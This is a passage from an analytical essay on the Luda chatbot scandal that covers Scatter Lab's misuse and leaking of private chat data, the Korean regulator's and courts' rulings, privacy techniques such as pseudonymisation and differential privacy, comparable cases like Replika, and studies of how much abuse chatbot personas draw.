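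Other accounts give different numbers. According to Cho, Scatter Lab told reporters it had published 100 conversations containing about 1,700 sentences. Oh reports 100 messages with more than 20 real names, but seems to confuse conversations with messages. The regulator's figures are the best to use because they come from an official investigation and are separate for messages, names and places.

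Scatter Lab said that these were samples for internal testing, and that its software had removed real names automatically but missed some. The files contained 22 names in 1,431 messages, or one for every 65, which gives a rough idea of how well such a filter worked. At that rate, 100 million messages would contain about 1.5 million names. This is not an estimate for Luda, because the sample was tiny and the company may have filtered the response database differently. But a reviewer could run the same check on a few thousand random messages before launch, and a similar result would be a good reason to stop the launch.

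The GitHub files were a very small part of the data, but each message in them could reveal more than it would in Luda's database because the files contained whole conversations, about 14 messages long on average. A first name means little by itself, but an acquaintance might well recognise a couple if it appears with a neighbourhood, a gender and a romantic relationship. The files were also public for about 15 months, and Scatter Lab could not recall any copies people made before it set the page to private.

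### Why the slurs came from existing data

The messages had other problems besides privacy. When users asked about lesbians, disabled people or Black people, Luda answered with disgust or contempt. Choi Eun-young reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy Following Sexual Harassment Allegations* that many people compared Luda with Microsoft's Tay, which users from anonymous forums had deliberately taught to make hateful remarks.

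Luda did not learn directly from its chats with users. Kim Jong-youn told Choi that the company would not train Luda directly on users' conversations, and that human labellers would first mark what was acceptable. Oh also states that Luda drew only on conversations collected before its release. A user could steer Luda towards an offensive reply, because its replies depended on the recent chat, but could not add that reply to the database.

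Oh also argues that Tay and Luda became offensive too quickly to have learned it from users, since Tay took hours and Luda took days. This is not convincing for Tay, because a bot that learns from every message can change within hours. The case for Luda doesn't depend on speed, because Luda was a retrieval chatbot and could send only what was in its database, so the offensive replies must have been there already.

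Some of the women in the database may have written about minorities with hatred, but Luda could also produce a slur by putting a harmless reply after the wrong question. In the exchange that Choi quotes, a user asks why Luda dislikes lesbians, and the answer begins, "I really hate that". The word "homosexuality" appears only in brackets, apparently as an explanation for readers. The original writer might have been complaining about a television programme. Kim made a similar point to Chea, saying that "I don't like that person" is discriminatory in some contexts and not in others.

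The two explanations require different remedies. A company can find a hateful message by searching the database, although reading all 100 million messages at one per second would take about 14 people a full year. That search will miss a harmless message that becomes hateful as a reply to certain questions. To find it, the company has to ask the finished bot about many groups of people and read the answers. The 2,000 people in Scatter Lab's pilot were too few to try everything that 820,000 users later did.

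The source of the slurs also affects who is responsible for them. Kim compared Luda to an immature child that was still learning, and Oh criticises this for spreading the blame to everyone who talked to the bot. The criticism seems right, because Scatter Lab had Luda's possible replies on its computers before anyone used the bot. Microsoft, by contrast, had to predict what strangers would teach Tay, and failed to do so.

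The company's later app, Zeta, does learn from its users, but less directly than Tay did. Moon reports that Zeta often shows users two possible replies and asks them to choose one, and that Scatter Lab uses these choices to retrain the model. Users can't insert their own sentences this way, but they can still shift the whole system towards whatever they find most exciting. A reviewer should therefore ask what the company does when the more popular reply is also the more harmful one.

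### Other sources of dialogue

A company that doesn't want to reuse private messages can pay people to write dialogue for the persona. The writers know what the text is for, and they can invent every name and address. But a writer who produced 60 good replies an hour for 2,000 hours a year would finish 120,000, so 100 million replies would take one person more than 800 years. Paid writing therefore suits a small response database, or a set of examples for a language model that has already been trained on other text.

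Another option is to ask people to donate real chats. Kim told Chea that after the scandal, Scatter Lab had updated the terms of Science of Love and was asking its users again for consent to use their conversations. But this doesn't give the other person in the chat a say. A company would have to ask both people, and still remove details about anyone else they had mentioned.

Synthetic data may seem to avoid the problem because no real person wrote it. The *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*, from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, describes it as artificial data generated by a purpose-built mathematical model, which can be an AI system. For a companion chatbot, a language model could write millions of conversations between invented friends.

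But that language model also had to be trained on data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that companies and regulators mostly judge whether a particular dataset is anonymous, although publishing either the synthetic data or the model that produced it can put the people whose data it was trained on at risk. They studied tables of records, but the concern also applies to chats. If Scatter Lab had trained a generator on the 9.4 billion messages and filled Luda's database with its output, some real messages might have been repeated. A reviewer who is told that data is synthetic should ask what its generator was trained on.

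Developers can try to filter out synthetic records that reveal real ones. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency* (2025) evaluates such filters and concludes that they must improve substantially before anyone can rely on them for sensitive uses such as medicine. Private romantic chats are surely sensitive too.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. The developer adds carefully measured randomness during training, so that the result would be nearly the same with or without any one person's data. For any possible result,

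p(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × p(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Stronger protection also requires more randomness, which usually makes the model worse.

With chat data, the developer also has to decide what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers only a single message, it weakens with each additional message from the same person. At ε = 0.1 per message, the limit for someone with 50 messages is e^5, a factor of about 148, which offers little protection. Luda's training data had an average of nearly 15,700 messages per user. The guarantee would have to cover everything a person wrote, including their messages in chats that other people uploaded.

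Pseudonymising the data is a more modest alternative. For example, "Minji is at her flat in Mapo" might become "[name] is at her flat in [place]". Companies like this approach because it keeps the natural style of real conversation, and it also reduces the damage if the data leaks. According to Min's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, the PIPC revised its guidelines on the practice on 31 March 2026.

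Pseudonymising messages requires finding names in free text, which is difficult, and a company can easily overstate how well it has done this. Scatter Lab argued in court that it had pseudonymised Luda's data sufficiently. A Seoul court rejected this argument in June 2025, and the company has appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Pseudonymisation also doesn't relieve the discomfort of having a stranger receive your words. A woman might recognise an apology she sent to her boyfriend even though it contains no names. When Chea raised this with Kim, he agreed that filtering would not be enough if users could not accept it, and said the company was therefore training the next Luda to generate only new sentences.

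### What a generative model fixes

Luda 2.0 has no response database. Yoon compares its language model, Luda Gen 1, with the model it replaced.

| | Earlier model | Luda Gen 1 |
|---|---|---|
| How it replies | Selects a stored message | Composes a new one |
| Size | 130 million parameters | 2.3 billion parameters |
| Recent chat it can use | 15 turns | 30 turns |
| Other information it uses | None | The time and a profile |

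(Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.)

Lee Seungjin reports that Scatter Lab designed the new system not to send sentences written by people, and pseudonymised the personal information in its training data. Not sending people's sentences removes the most direct way a young woman's message could reach a stranger.

The first Luda sounded like a woman in her twenties because women in their twenties had written its replies. A generative chatbot can get its persona from a profile and a limited amount of extra training, so a company no longer has to take young women's private messages to imitate a young woman. Scatter Lab could therefore keep the female student persona and still train Luda 2.0 on data without specific gender or age information.

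The remaining issue is memorisation, where a language model reproduces parts of its training data. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the word that came next in the text. For most sentences, many different words could follow, so the best the model can do is learn general patterns. But if the same address repeatedly follows "I live in", the model can improve its predictions by learning that address.

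Memorisation makes a model far more likely to reproduce a whole address, because the probabilities of the words multiply. If the model has never seen an eight-word address and gives each correct word a probability of 0.01, the chance of producing the whole address is 0.01^8, or one in ten million billion. If it has memorised the address and gives each word a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

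Koo reports that Scatter Lab argued in 2021 that there was absolutely no risk of a leak, because the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored them as "vector values", or lists of numbers. But information stored as numbers can still be recoverable, as it is in a digital photograph. The risk depends on whether someone can get the original text back out by asking the right questions.

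Developers can make this less likely. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) lists two steps the company takes before training: excluding websites that mainly collect personal data, and trying to identify and remove duplicate content. Removing duplicates is more useful here than in a response database, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. It works less well on private chats, since a woman who gives her address to ten friends will probably word the message differently each time, leaving the same address in ten different sentences.

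Blocking exact copies has a similar weakness, because a paraphrase can still reveal private information. Kim told Chea that the new Luda would rewrite what it had learned, so that "I'm still doing this" might become "I'm working hard". That example is harmless because the original sentence contains nothing private. But if a woman had written, "I'm leaving my flat above the Mapo bakery on Friday", a model could turn this into "Friday's my last day living over that bakery in Mapo", which reveals the same details even though it matches no sentence in the training data.

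A generative model can also invent an address. A user who is given an address can't tell whether it belongs to a real person in the training data, a real person outside it, or nobody. To find out, an inspector needs access to the training data and a way to search it for paraphrases as well as exact matches.

The developer can test for memorisation before launch by putting a few invented names and addresses into the training data and checking whether anyone can extract them from the trained model. The developer can also type the beginning of real training messages and check how often the model completes them correctly. Attacks on deployed products tend to succeed less often than laboratory results suggest, partly because outsiders don't know which words to begin with. An ex-partner might know, though, so the test should include people who are given that kind of knowledge.

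Scatter Lab did not describe tests like these when it explained its new methods. Kim told Chea that the company removed identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, and that outside experts regularly evaluated the process. Ha Joo-young, the company's lawyer, told Moon that it had built new anonymisation processes and brought in experts. Neither gave a figure for how many names the process missed. The company did publish that 99.56% of Luda 2.0's responses in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. At that rate, a user who received 300 replies in a day would get one or two unsafe ones, and Lee Seungjin's report does not explain whether a leaked address would count as unsafe.

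The change in data handling does not seem to have made Luda less appealing. In a three-week trial in October 2022, users of the new version talked to it about 40% more each week than users of the previous model, according to Lee Seungjin. The new model was also much larger, so the trial can't show how much the change in data mattered. Still, it suggests that a company can make a likeable companion without repeating real people's messages.

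## Getting valid consent for chat data

Scatter Lab believed it already had permission to build Luda from its customers' chats. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data, and the company treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. Asia Economy reported that in January 2021 the company maintained there was "no legal issue" with this consent, while users demanded that it destroy the KakaoTalk data. The PIPC rejected this position on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating.

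### The eight violations

The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) and issued corrective orders and penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900 at the time). Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) splits the total into two parts, 55.5 million won as a surcharge and the other 47.8 million as an administrative fine. The violations Jo lists fall into three groups.

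| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to inform users clearly and get their clear consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Kept the data of people who had closed their accounts |
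| Text At and Science of Love | Neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Luda | Collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Luda | Used KakaoTalk messages beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Published pseudonymised data containing details that could identify people |

The five violations in Scatter Lab's older apps affected what it could safely build, though they would have broken the law even if it had never made a chatbot. A woman who closed her Science of Love account might have assumed that her chats were deleted, but the company still had them. Many chats in an app for analysing romances must also have touched on sex. Information about sex lives needs its own consent, so even a clear general consent form would not have covered those chats.

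### Why a "new service" clause was not enough

The PIPC did not accept that logging in to an app showed agreement to a service like Luda, which, as Park explains, could reveal the contents of a person's conversations to others. Someone who uploads a chat to find out whether a man likes her might expect the company to use it to improve the analysis or build another advice tool, but she would hardly expect a chatbot to send her sentences to strangers.

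The commission decided that users could not have anticipated from the words "new service development" that their messages would be used for Luda. It also thought that such a vague clause restricted people's control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict. Since the clause did not cover Luda, Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

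According to Park, companies often collect data before they know what they will build, and find it hard to return to everyone for consent later. They therefore write a broad consent clause at the start, but the broader the clause, the less people learn from it about what they are accepting, and the more likely a regulator is to reject it. Park would like legislators to define fair uses of such data.

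Getting new consent from existing users is a real problem, but it was easier for Scatter Lab than for many companies. Its customers logged in to its apps, so it could have shown them a new request the next time they did. It did ask Science of Love's users for consent again after the scandal. A request at login would not have reached people who had closed their accounts, but Scatter Lab should have destroyed their data anyway.

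A request that passed the commission's test might have read: "We would like to use your chats to build a chatbot. It may send your sentences to other people, word for word. You can refuse and still get your analysis." Many customers would presumably have refused, and the company would still have had to ask the other person in each chat.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, PIPC chairman Yoon Jong-in said that even the experts disagreed about the case and that the debate was more intense than ever before. A later PIPC guide on using public data for AI, from July 2024, does not count private conversations as public. Developers therefore can't defend using them by pointing out that companies train many language models on public web pages without asking each writer. The law firm Shin & Kim summarises the guide in *개인정보보호위원회, ‘AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (2024).

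### The GitHub files and the pseudonymisation rule

Article 28-2 of PIPA allows a company to process pseudonymised information without consent for purposes such as statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest, according to an English text in *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information* (2024). If the company gives this information to a third party, it must leave out anything that somebody could use to identify an individual.

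The commission applied the second rule to the 1,431 messages that Scatter Lab had put on GitHub. By making them public, the company had provided them to an unlimited number of third parties, and they still contained first names, place names, genders and relationships. The rule covers details that could be used to identify someone, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a stranger actually recognised anyone.

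Some of the messages described as pseudonymised still contained names. Scatter Lab said it had run software to remove them, but the software missed some, so the commission was judging a failed attempt at pseudonymisation. Without that attempt, the company would have had even less of a defence, since it would have published private chats without permission.

Park argues that the law should not punish a company for failing to remove every identifying detail unless the failure was intentional or grossly negligent. He adds that a business can find it very hard to judge how thorough it must be. At the time, the PIPC's guidelines on pseudonymisation gave standards only for structured data, such as tables with a column for names. The commission added standards for free text, including chat records, in February 2024, as Shin & Kim explain in *개인정보보호위원회, 비정형데이터 가명처리 관련 ‘가명정보 처리 가이드라인’ 개정* (2024).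 Companies now have to weigh the purpose, setting and sensitivity of the data when deciding which details could identify someone.

The company can fairly be excused for missing an unusual clue, such as a description of somebody's workplace, because there was no standard in 2021. But it should have caught the first names, which it had set out to remove and could have found by reading the files. At one message every five seconds, a person could read all 1,431 messages in about two hours.

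### Counting the children

According to Yonhap, the commission counted 48,000 children under 14 on Text At, 120,000 on Science of Love and 39,000 on Luda. These add up to 207,000, which most reports round to 200,000. Scatter Lab had set no age limit for its apps and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, did not verify ages at sign-up.

The total is probably not the exact number of children. If the commission added the figures for the three services together, a 13-year-old who used both Science of Love and Luda would count twice. Yonhap does not explain how the commission determined users' ages. If the commission relied on birth dates that users had typed in, it would have missed every child who claimed to be older. The figure for Luda alone, about 5% of the bot's 750,000 users, avoids double counting across services.

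Without age checks, Scatter Lab also couldn't be sure that the 100 million messages in its response database were written by women in their twenties, as it said they were. If a 15-year-old girl gave her age as 20, her messages could have entered the database, and Luda, an adult persona, could then have used her romantic messages in chats with strangers.

After the decision, Scatter Lab said it would restrict its services for children under 14.

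### How large the penalty was

Dividing 103.3 million won among the 600,000 users whose messages trained Luda gives about 172 won each, or 15 US cents. The amount per person is lower if the people they chatted with are included. If each user had uploaded conversations with just one other person, and nobody was counted twice, it would be 86 won.

The penalty was also small compared with the value of the data. It equals about one won for each of the 100 million messages in the response database, and no company could hire writers at that rate. Science of Love charged about $4.50 for an analysis, so roughly 20,600 sales, or one for every 29 people whose chats Scatter Lab used, would have covered the whole penalty.

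The commission has imposed much larger penalties since. In May 2024 it fined Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, 15.1 billion won over a leak of about 65,000 users' data, according to Yonhap. This was about 232,000 won per person, some 1,350 times the figure for Luda, but the difference is a poor measure of how seriously the commission took each case, because Kakao is a far larger company and PIPA ties surcharges to revenue. Kakao challenged the fine and lost in January 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'*.

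Scatter Lab's penalty over Luda was only about 1% of the total the commission imposed in 2021. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, puts that total at 9.1 billion won and the 2022 total at 102.5 billion. The bad publicity and the loss of its main product probably cost the startup more than the penalty did.

### The users' lawsuit

Around 400 people sued Scatter Lab in January 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). Their lawyers asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to ensure that the company preserved the chat database as evidence. This conflicted with other users' demand that Scatter Lab destroy everything immediately. Both requests make sense, since a woman may want her messages deleted but also need them to prove that the company had them.

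The court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. Hogan Lovells reports that the court, like the PIPC, found no clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the model counted as "scientific research".

Article 28-2 lets a company use personal data without consent only if the data is pseudonymised and the purpose is permitted. The exemption would not have applied if Scatter Lab had removed every name but used the chats only to sell a product, nor would it apply to a genuine research project that kept the names in.

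The research argument has some merit, because training a new kind of language model involves experiments, and Park read the exemption in 2021 as allowing pseudonymisation for developing new services. Engineers might also study billions of messages to learn which replies suit which questions, and the results could be useful to science. But Luda's daily operation is much harder to describe as research, because sending one woman's reply to a teenager on Facebook Messenger was part of providing the product. A company that relies on a research exemption should therefore be able to show where the research stopped and the product began.

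The court ordered Scatter Lab to pay each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $292), roughly 580 to 2,300 times the regulator's penalty per person. Han's *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"* reports that in an earlier case, a court awarded 100,000 won each to members of the shopping site Interpark after hackers stole its customer data. The lowest award against Scatter Lab was the same amount, even though Scatter Lab had deliberately used its customers' chats.

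The awards add up to little because so few people sued. If all of the original 400 received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 160 million won. If all 600,000 users received the minimum, it would owe 60 billion won, which could easily ruin a startup. People who never used the apps would find it hardest to claim, because they have no account to point to and may have no proof that someone they texted uploaded their messages.

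Scatter Lab appealed, according to Wooyoung Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025). Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal, so a higher court could change the amounts or accept one of the defences.

### Destroying the model

A company that is only fined can keep what it built from the data. In January 2025 the PIPC went further in a case about Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment service. Kakao Pay had given the Chinese payment company Alipay information about 40.45 million users, including phone numbers and email addresses. Alipay used it to build a model for Apple that scored how likely customers were to miss payments. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the commission ordered Alipay to erase the model itself.

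The commission also fined Kakao Pay 5.96 billion won, or about 147 won per person. This was less than the 172 won in Luda's case, so the order to Alipay affected what the companies could keep more than the fine did. Min argues that such orders remove the asset a developer hopes to make money from. He adds that the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally issued such orders, while European regulators have so far concentrated on the underlying data.

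Kakao Pay sued to overturn its penalties and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court on 11 June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The court's reasoning on consent closely resembles the PIPC's reasoning about Luda. Users had agreed to let Kakao Pay identify them and settle their bills, but the court did not consider this specific and clear consent to a credit score. Kakao Pay had even sent the data of customers who did not use Apple's services. Sung does not mention the order to erase the model, so this account is not evidence that the order would survive a challenge from Alipay.

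For Luda, an order like this would have had to cover at least the response database and the model that ranked the replies. Without the database, the bot would have had no replies to send, and nobody's messages would have reached strangers again. If Scatter Lab had also lost the model, it would have lost what it had learned from 9.4 billion messages and had to start again with data it could lawfully use.

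Koo reported in January 2021 that the company had announced it would discard both the database and the model. An order to delete them might therefore have changed less than it seems. The main advantage would have been that the commission could check the deletion, so the public wouldn't have had to trust the company's promise. An order could also have covered backups and any other models trained on the same chats, but it couldn't have recalled copies of the model that people had already downloaded from GitHub.

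Destroying a whole model can be excessive when only a small part of its data is unlawful. If 1% of users had not consented, the fairer remedy might be to remove their messages and retrain the model. This would not have worked for Luda, because all the customers had accepted the same defective clause and the company could not safely keep any of their chats.

Deleting a woman's messages from the files after training also doesn't remove their effect on the model, because training adjusts the model's parameters a little after each batch of text, and each adjustment affects the ones that follow. The most reliable remedy is to train again without her messages, which the company can do only if it knows which messages were hers. Min therefore advises companies to keep records that link each set of data to its legal basis, and to build systems that let them trace and withdraw the data.

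An old model can also influence a new one, even after the company deletes the old one. The company might have used the old model to choose or label the new model's training data, or used its parameters as the new model's starting point. There is no evidence that Scatter Lab did either with Luda 2.0, but a regulator that orders a company to destroy a model should also ask whether the company used it to build others.

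### Italy's case against Replika

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika while the service was still running. On 2 February 2023, it ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The PIPC did not have to decide whether to halt Luda, because Scatter Lab suspended the bot as the investigation began.

The Garante's main concern was children. Luka's terms barred children under 13 and required parental permission for users under 18, but at registration the app asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who then said they were minors. The Garante cited replies unsuitable for children and warned that a bot designed to affect people's moods could be riskier for young or emotionally fragile users.

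Scatter Lab relied largely on consent, but Luka did not have to. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also lets a company process data when this is necessary to carry out a contract with the user. The Garante pointed out that a contract could not justify Replika's processing of children's data, since Italian law does not let children make such a contract. A company that relies on contracts can therefore have a valid legal basis for processing adults' data but none for processing the data of minors it failed to keep out.

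The Garante suspended the block in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes, but continued its investigation. In a decision dated 10 April 2025 and published that May, it fined the company €5 million. It found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not properly identified the legal basis for its various uses of data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way of checking their ages. The Garante also tested the age check that Luka had since introduced and found it deficient in several respects.

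The fine was more than 50 times Scatter Lab's penalty, though the Italian case involved no leaked names and no messages taken from another app. This suggests that the size of a penalty depends at least as much on the law and the company as on the harm. The Garante fined Luka over its treatment of the bot's users, whereas the South Korean case was mainly about people whose messages were used to build the bot. The Garante has also opened a separate inquiry, closer to the Luda case, into how Luka trained its language model. It covers what data the company used and whether it anonymised or pseudonymised that data.

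### When stored chats leak

A company that gets valid consent can still expose users' conversations. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had exposed more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users, along with more than 600,000 images and videos. Cybernews's researchers found the data in August, and the Hong Kong developer that ran both apps, Imagime Interactive, later closed off access.

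The developer used Kafka, a program that passes streams of data between the parts of a service, and had left its server open to the internet without a password. Anyone who had the address could read what users and their companions were sending each other, much of which was sexual.

The exposed data did not include names or email addresses, but it did include IP addresses and device identifiers. An IP address shows roughly where someone is connecting from, and a device identifier stays the same from one session to the next. Someone with another leaked database containing the same identifiers could match the two and put names to the conversations. People also tend to name themselves in long conversations with a companion, and the exposed data averaged about 107 messages per user.

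The leak involved about 30,000 times as many messages as Scatter Lab's GitHub files. It also came from the product's normal operation, so a company can't prevent this kind of accident by cleaning its training data. The company has to protect live conversations and keep fewer of them, since an attacker who finds an open server can't read deleted messages.

### Questions about any chat dataset

A month after the Luda decision, the commission published a checklist for developers and operators of AI systems, the PIPC's *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021). It includes both legal duties and recommendations, and notes that the right way to meet them depends on how a company processes data. For a companion chatbot, a reviewer could ask:

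- What exactly did people read, and what did they click, when they gave their consent? The reviewer should see the screen as it was on that date. If a stranger who reads it can't predict that the chats will train a companion, the consent is probably too vague.
- Who else wrote the messages, and did they agree? A company that has only the uploader's consent should be able to remove the other person's half of the conversation, including anything that the uploader quoted from it.
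- How does the company know how old the writers were? It should report how many ages it verified and how many it merely accepted.
- Does the data include sex, health or other sensitive subjects, and is there a separate consent for them?
- When somebody closes an account, which copies does the company delete? A reviewer can open a test account, upload an invented chat, close the account and then search the training files for it.
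- If the company relies on pseudonymisation, how many names did a human reader find in a random sample afterwards? If it also claims a research purpose, which of its activities are research?
- Which models learned from this data, directly or through an earlier model? The company should know how long it would take to rebuild each of them without it.
- Where are users' conversations with the finished bot, who can open them, and when does the company delete them? The answer should cover logs, backups and the servers that pass messages along, as well as the main database.

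## Estimating the abuse a persona will draw

Posts about sexualising Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda caused a public row. On 8 January 2021, after the row had begun, chief executive Kim Jong-youn said it was "fully expected" that people would treat an AI in socially unacceptable ways, according to Choi Eun-young. Kim did not say how much abuse the company had expected, or whether a different persona would have drawn less.

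A company needs both estimates before it chooses a persona. Researchers have counted abuse in chat logs since 2004, but mostly with bots that weren't sold as companions. They have seldom changed a bot's gender alone, and they have hardly studied its age.

### The first log studies

Some of the earliest figures come from Jabberwacky, a website chatbot made for entertainment and company, which learned its replies from what its users typed. For *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter read part of its log for 22 November 2004. Of 136 conversations in English, 14 were mainly about hard-core sex, and most of these were harshly abusive. Jabberwacky couldn't discuss the subject and its replies steered away from it, but these users carried on for 10 turns on average. Other users called the bot a liar when it contradicted itself, or stupid when they wanted to stress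 that it was a machine.

These figures are hard to turn into a rate for all users because the sample overrepresents long conversations. De Angeli and Carpenter included every conversation with more than 20 user messages but only a selection of the shorter ones, so long conversations made up 70% of the sample but only about a fifth of that day's total. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on how long abusive users tend to stay.

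They also found that about 10% of the common word stems in the log were abusive. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) gives the same percentage. This seems to be a share of the vocabulary, which can be very different from the share of messages that are abusive. For example, if users send "hello" 5,000 times and "idiot" 10 times, half of the vocabulary is abusive but only 0.2% of the messages are.

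Neither paper describes Jabberwacky as female, so a bot evidently doesn't need a female persona to attract sexual abuse. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that people insult a chatbot to set themselves apart from it, and that they see themselves as its master. If so, a company that replaced a female persona with a male one would still face considerable abuse. But this is a theory about users' motives, which the logs can't confirm.

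De Angeli and Carpenter mention an earlier study in which volunteers talked to a chatbot for a week and then handed in their logs. Those logs contained less abuse, and milder abuse, probably because the volunteers knew that researchers would read them. A company that tells its recruited testers it will read their chats could similarly underestimate the abuse its chatbot will draw.

In a later paper, *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) analysed the logs of nine chatbots: three with a female body on the screen, three with a male body, one female and one male without a body, and a robot. Using their own dictionary of sexual slang and insults, they found that users directed more swear words and more sexual attention, both open and veiled, at the female bots. Users also applied negative stereotypes to them more often. De Angeli (2012), summarising the same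 paper, adds that giving a bot any gender made users less inhibited. A male persona might therefore draw less abuse than a female one but more than a robot.

Comparing several bots of each gender is better than comparing one female bot with one male bot, because the quirks of any single bot matter less. But female bots may differ from male ones in ways other than gender. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, observes that designers put more effort into making female agents attractive and realistic. If an attractive picture is what draws the sexual remarks, a company could keep the persona female and reduce the abuse by changing how she looks.

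### ConvAbuse

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) has the most careful labelling of abuse. It uses messages that real users sent to three very different systems.

| System | Signs of gender | Purpose | Period | Labels that were abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Female name and voice | Social chat with Alexa users in the United States | 2017–2018 | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | Female-sounding name | Imitating a psychotherapist in text, on a research institute's website | 2002–2007 | 21.2% |
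| CarbonBot | None | Persuading people on Facebook Messenger to offset their flights | 2019–2020 | 6.7% |

Eight gender studies students labelled the messages. They saw each message together with the bot's previous reply and one earlier turn from each side, since a remark can be harmless or abusive depending on what came before. They scored it on a five-step scale:

- 1: not abusive
- 0: ambiguous
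- −1: impolite or mildly offensive
- −2: insulting or aggressive
- −3: strongly abusive, with open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination

The students then recorded whom the abuse was aimed at, whether it was explicit or implicit, and which of eight types it belonged to, such as sexual harassment, sexism, racism or attacks on intelligence. A message could belong to several types. At least three students labelled each of the 6,837 messages, which produced 20,710 ratings.

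Cercas Curry and her colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the students agreed with each other, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students reached 0.84 on sexual harassment and 0.69 on whether a message was abusive at all, but only 0.46 on severity and 0.26 on whether abuse was explicit. A company can therefore count sexual harassment fairly reliably, but its count of "severe" abuse will depend a lot on who labels the messages.

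In the chatbot data, 27% of the messages were considered abusive by at least one student, and 92% of the abuse was aimed at the bot. In the tweets that Cercas Curry and colleagues used for comparison, only 47% of the abuse was aimed at the other person in the exchange. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse of the chatbots, sexism 19% and attacks on intelligence 12%. Training a filter on social media will therefore give it too few examples of the kinds of abuse that chatbots mostly receive.

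The 27% is not a forecast of how much abuse a new bot will get, because the researchers deliberately looked for abuse. For Alana and ELIZA, they sorted conversations into six groups by the share of sentences containing words from lists of profanities and slurs (0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%), and sampled from each group. If 95% of a bot's conversations contained no such words and researchers sampled equally from the six groups, five-sixths of their sample would come from the other 5%. CarbonBot had so few messages that they labelled all of them, so its 6.7% is the only one of the three figures that resembles a true rate.

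Alana drew significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA or CarbonBot, which drew more attacks on intelligence and more general abuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a female name may not be enough to trigger strong stereotypes, since ELIZA had one too.

This fits the 2012 study, but it is weak evidence that Alana's gender caused the harassment, because the three systems differ in so many ways. Alana talked aloud to people in their homes, ELIZA exchanged typed messages with visitors to an academic website more than ten years earlier, and CarbonBot talked about flights. People who want to offset a flight have little reason to flirt with a bot, whatever its name, and people may say things to a loudspeaker for a laugh that they would not bother to type. Alana might have drawn just as much sexual harassment with a man's name and voice.

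The statistical tests also seem to compare what share of the abuse was sexual, rather than how often users harassed each bot. They cover 2,505 items for Alana and CarbonBot and 3,914 for Alana and ELIZA, which is close to the number of abusive labels for each pair. A bot can have a high share and still receive little harassment. If users send one bot 50 abusive messages, 30 of them sexual, and another bot 200, 80 of them sexual, the first has the higher share (60% against 40%) but the second has received far more harassment. Three students' labels for the same message also aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

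### Changing only the gender

A better test keeps the bot the same and changes only the gender that people see. *Ascribed gender and characteristics of a visually androgynous Teachable Agent* (Kirkegaard, Tärning and colleagues, 2014) reports a small pilot that came close to this, using educational software for children aged 10 to 12. All the children worked with the same androgynous character, then said whether it seemed like a boy or a girl and chose words to describe it. The 21 who saw a boy chose an average of 5.6 positive and 2.0 negative words. The 9 who saw a girl chose 4.0 positive and 2.8 negative words, so 41% of their words were negative, compared with 26% for the children who saw a boy.

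Boys who thought the character was a girl used the most negative words, 4.5 on average. But the children decided what gender the character had, and those who saw a girl may have differed from the others. A child who disliked the character may also have been more likely to take it for a girl. And calling a character names on a questionnaire isn't quite the same as abusing it in conversation.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma online with partners whose gender the researchers had assigned. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player gains most by defecting against someone who cooperates. An icon and a line of text labelled each partner as a human or an AI, and as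 male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

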